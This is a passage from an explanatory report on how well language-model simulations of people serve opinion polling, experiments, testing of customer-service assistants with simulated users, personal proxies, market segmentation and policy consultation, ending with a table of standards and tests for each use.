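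Results for real behaviour can be far worse. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate people in vaccination trials. Models that hadn't learned from the trial's pilot data missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the treatment effects they predicted varied erratically in sign and size. Errors this large leave little room for both arms to be wrong by the same amount. If 20% of untreated people get vaccinated but the simulation predicts 95%, the simulated treatment can add at most 5 points. The models were older than those Vivalt used, and the method and outcome also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

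To learn whether a treatment works better for some people than for others, an experimenter needs a simulation that gets the differences between groups right in both arms. *The AI interviewer* describes a test by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A researcher can therefore trust a model more to rank messages for everyone than to choose a message for each group. When estimating an effect for publication, researchers should use the simulation to supplement human participants, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also proposes, and apply a correction like the one for survey averages.

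### Testing AI assistants with simulated users

Developers also simulate the people who talk to their products. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants, one language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and another plays the assistant. Software then checks whether the assistant made the right changes to a database.

If every simulated customer behaves in the likeliest way, such a test can favour the wrong assistant. Suppose nine users in ten explain their problem clearly and the tenth is vague or angry:

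| | Success with clear users | Success with difficult users | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Assistant B | 94% | 80% | 92.6% |

A test with only clear users would rank A above B, although B fails less often in practice. More than half of A's failures come from the difficult tenth of users. A simulator that predicted each user's most likely behaviour could be right for 90% of users and still be useless for finding these failures.

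The developer needs distribution matching of behaviour, but realistic frequencies aren't always enough. If one user in a hundred does something dangerous, a test with 100 realistic conversations has a 37% chance of containing none of them. It is better to simulate many such users and then give each a smaller weight when calculating the overall success rate.

Simulated users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended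 to give all the details at once and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. The people were paid to play a part, so real customers with their own money at stake may be even harder to deal with.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When a prompt described the differences to GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

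A simulated test can also get the average roughly right while being wrong about particular groups of tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench tasks in six equal groups, chosen because GPT-4o had succeeded on them with simulated users in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five attempts. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design, and with people in the US GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time. But with those people it succeeded 30.8% of the time in the 0% group and 39.0% in the 60% group. The absolute gap between simulated and human results averaged 15.1 points across the groups. Some of that gap is an artefact, because five failures in a row can be bad luck and GPT-4o might also have done better on those tasks in a sixth simulated attempt.

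Seshadri and colleagues call this average gap a calibration error, and Zhou and colleagues use the term similarly. But the gap is a difference between success rates with simulated and real users. It involves no stated probabilities, so it doesn't test calibrated prediction. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group, so a developer who relied on the simulation would misjudge the product's performance most for the users it served worst.

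*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations to find which behaviours the simulators miss. A model described how each user made requests, responded and gave background, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Comparing the clusters shows which common behaviours a simulator leaves out and which rare ones it produces too often. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, did better on writing (0.411), but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Two sets of real users with similar goals were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 on writing. Combining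 simulators with different habits matched the real distribution more closely than either simulator did alone, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single model to play all the users.

A test user also has to stick to the assigned task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the assistant asks for it, which removes part of the task. The benchmark measures how well simulated users follow the script and explicitly excludes realism. A developer needs test users to do both, but following the script can conflict with realism because real people forget details and change their minds.

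Simulated users can still be useful for comparing assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that in an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, although this result covers only maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

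### Personalisation and digital proxies

Product recommenders and digital proxies both need calibrated predictions for each person. A recommender has to predict what one customer will choose, and a proxy acts for its owner, for example by accepting or declining a meeting. Matching the population's distribution of answers doesn't help, because a simulation can match it perfectly even if the answers are shuffled among people. Drawing a person's answer at random from the predicted probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one, only adds errors.

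The probabilities matter as much as the best guess, because they determine when the proxy should ask its owner instead of acting. Suppose a correct decision saves the owner one minute and a wrong one costs ten. With probability $p$ of being right, acting is worthwhile only if

$$p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 10$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 91%. A proxy that is right 75% of the time can still be useful if it can identify the cases above that threshold. If it is overconfident, like the small model that gave its wrong predictions of "likes" an average probability of 72%, it will act when it should ask.

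*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* covers reactions on social media, but its title fairly summarizes most results on individuals. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of opinions but not of behavior in games played for real money, and a proxy's decisions are more like those games than like a survey. Developers should test a proxy on its owner's later choices, and let it act alone only on the kinds of decisions where its high probabilities have proved accurate.

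### Market segmentation

A company that segments its customers wants to know which group is most interested in a product and by how much. It needs the right distribution within each group, because neither a correct national total nor accurate guesses about individuals guarantee correct differences between groups.

Some decisions require only that a simulation rank groups correctly. In Verasight's Senate test, the simulated differences between demographic groups had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, but they were too small. If true support for a product in three groups is 30%, 50% and 70%, a simulation that gives 42%, 50% and 58% still identifies the best group to target. But a company that launches the product only in groups where at least 60% of people want it would wrongly skip the third group.

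Elections are a favourable case for this method because party and past votes are so informative. On general attitudes, Chen and colleagues found that targeting by simulated answers would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the comparisons. A company should therefore check the order and size of the simulated gaps against a survey on a related subject, and see whether the simulated gaps are more accurate than assuming no differences between groups. The survey should cover the groups the company is least sure about. In the Senate test, those groups would have been young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, for whom the simulation made its largest errors.

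### Policy consultation

Governments have begun to use simulated publics to anticipate reactions to policies such as new zoning rules. These simulations should cover the full range of views, including those of small groups that a policy would affect severely. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes an attempt by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to test this. A model is given a group's demographics and some of the group's earlier answers, predicts the distribution of the group's answers to a new policy question, and is scored on how close the prediction is.

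If a model passed this test perfectly, an official could predict what residents would say about a new road, but the residents would still have had no part in the decision. A consultation lets people reject the question, propose a different route or learn something that changes their minds. It also gives them a reason to accept a decision they dislike. Replacing an election with a perfect forecast would have the same problem. The eWEEK article concludes that simulated publics must not replace consultation that the law requires, and that communities should be able to see and contest how a model represents them.

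Simulation could help at an earlier stage. Few people attend public meetings, and those who do may not be typical, so officials could use a cheap simulation to find an objection that nobody in the room would raise. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, suggests similar rules for political parties. In his view, parties shouldn't use simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics. They may use them to test a message if the simulation is good enough and the decision is minor and reversible, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. He warns that models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and outliers often change other people's opinions.

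Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a further worry in the same programme. If leaders use a model to learn what the public thinks and then repeat its output to the public, the simulated opinion may influence the real one. Later surveys could then seem to confirm the model's prediction even if it was wrong at the time.

### Uses, standards and tests

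Every test in the table needs human answers or outcomes that the developer didn't use to build the simulator.

| Use | Target | Standard | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polling | How common each opinion is now, overall and in each reported group | Distribution matching within groups, plus new answers from people | Distance from a new human poll, compared with the distance between two human polls |
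| Election forecasting | The result of a coming election | Calibrated prediction of results | Brier score and coverage of stated ranges over many races, compared with polling averages |
| Experiments: average effect | The difference between treated and untreated people | Calibrated prediction of effects | Squared error, slope and coverage on unpublished studies, compared with predicting the usual effect |
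| Experiments: effects by group | How the effect varies between groups | Distribution matching within groups, in both arms | Error in the differences between groups' effects |
| Testing AI assistants | Success with real users, and the causes of failure | Distribution matching of behaviour, with extra rare users | The same tasks with real people, by difficulty and type of user, and whether the ranking of assistants holds |
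| Personalisation and proxies | One person's choice | Calibrated prediction for individuals | A proper scoring rule on the person's later choices, compared with the most common choice |
| Market segmentation | Differences between groups | Distribution matching within groups | Order and size of the gaps in a human survey, compared with assuming no gaps |
| Policy consultation | The views of affected people, and their part in the decision | Distribution matching when preparing; neither standard can replace taking part | Whether the simulation anticipated the objections that people then raised |
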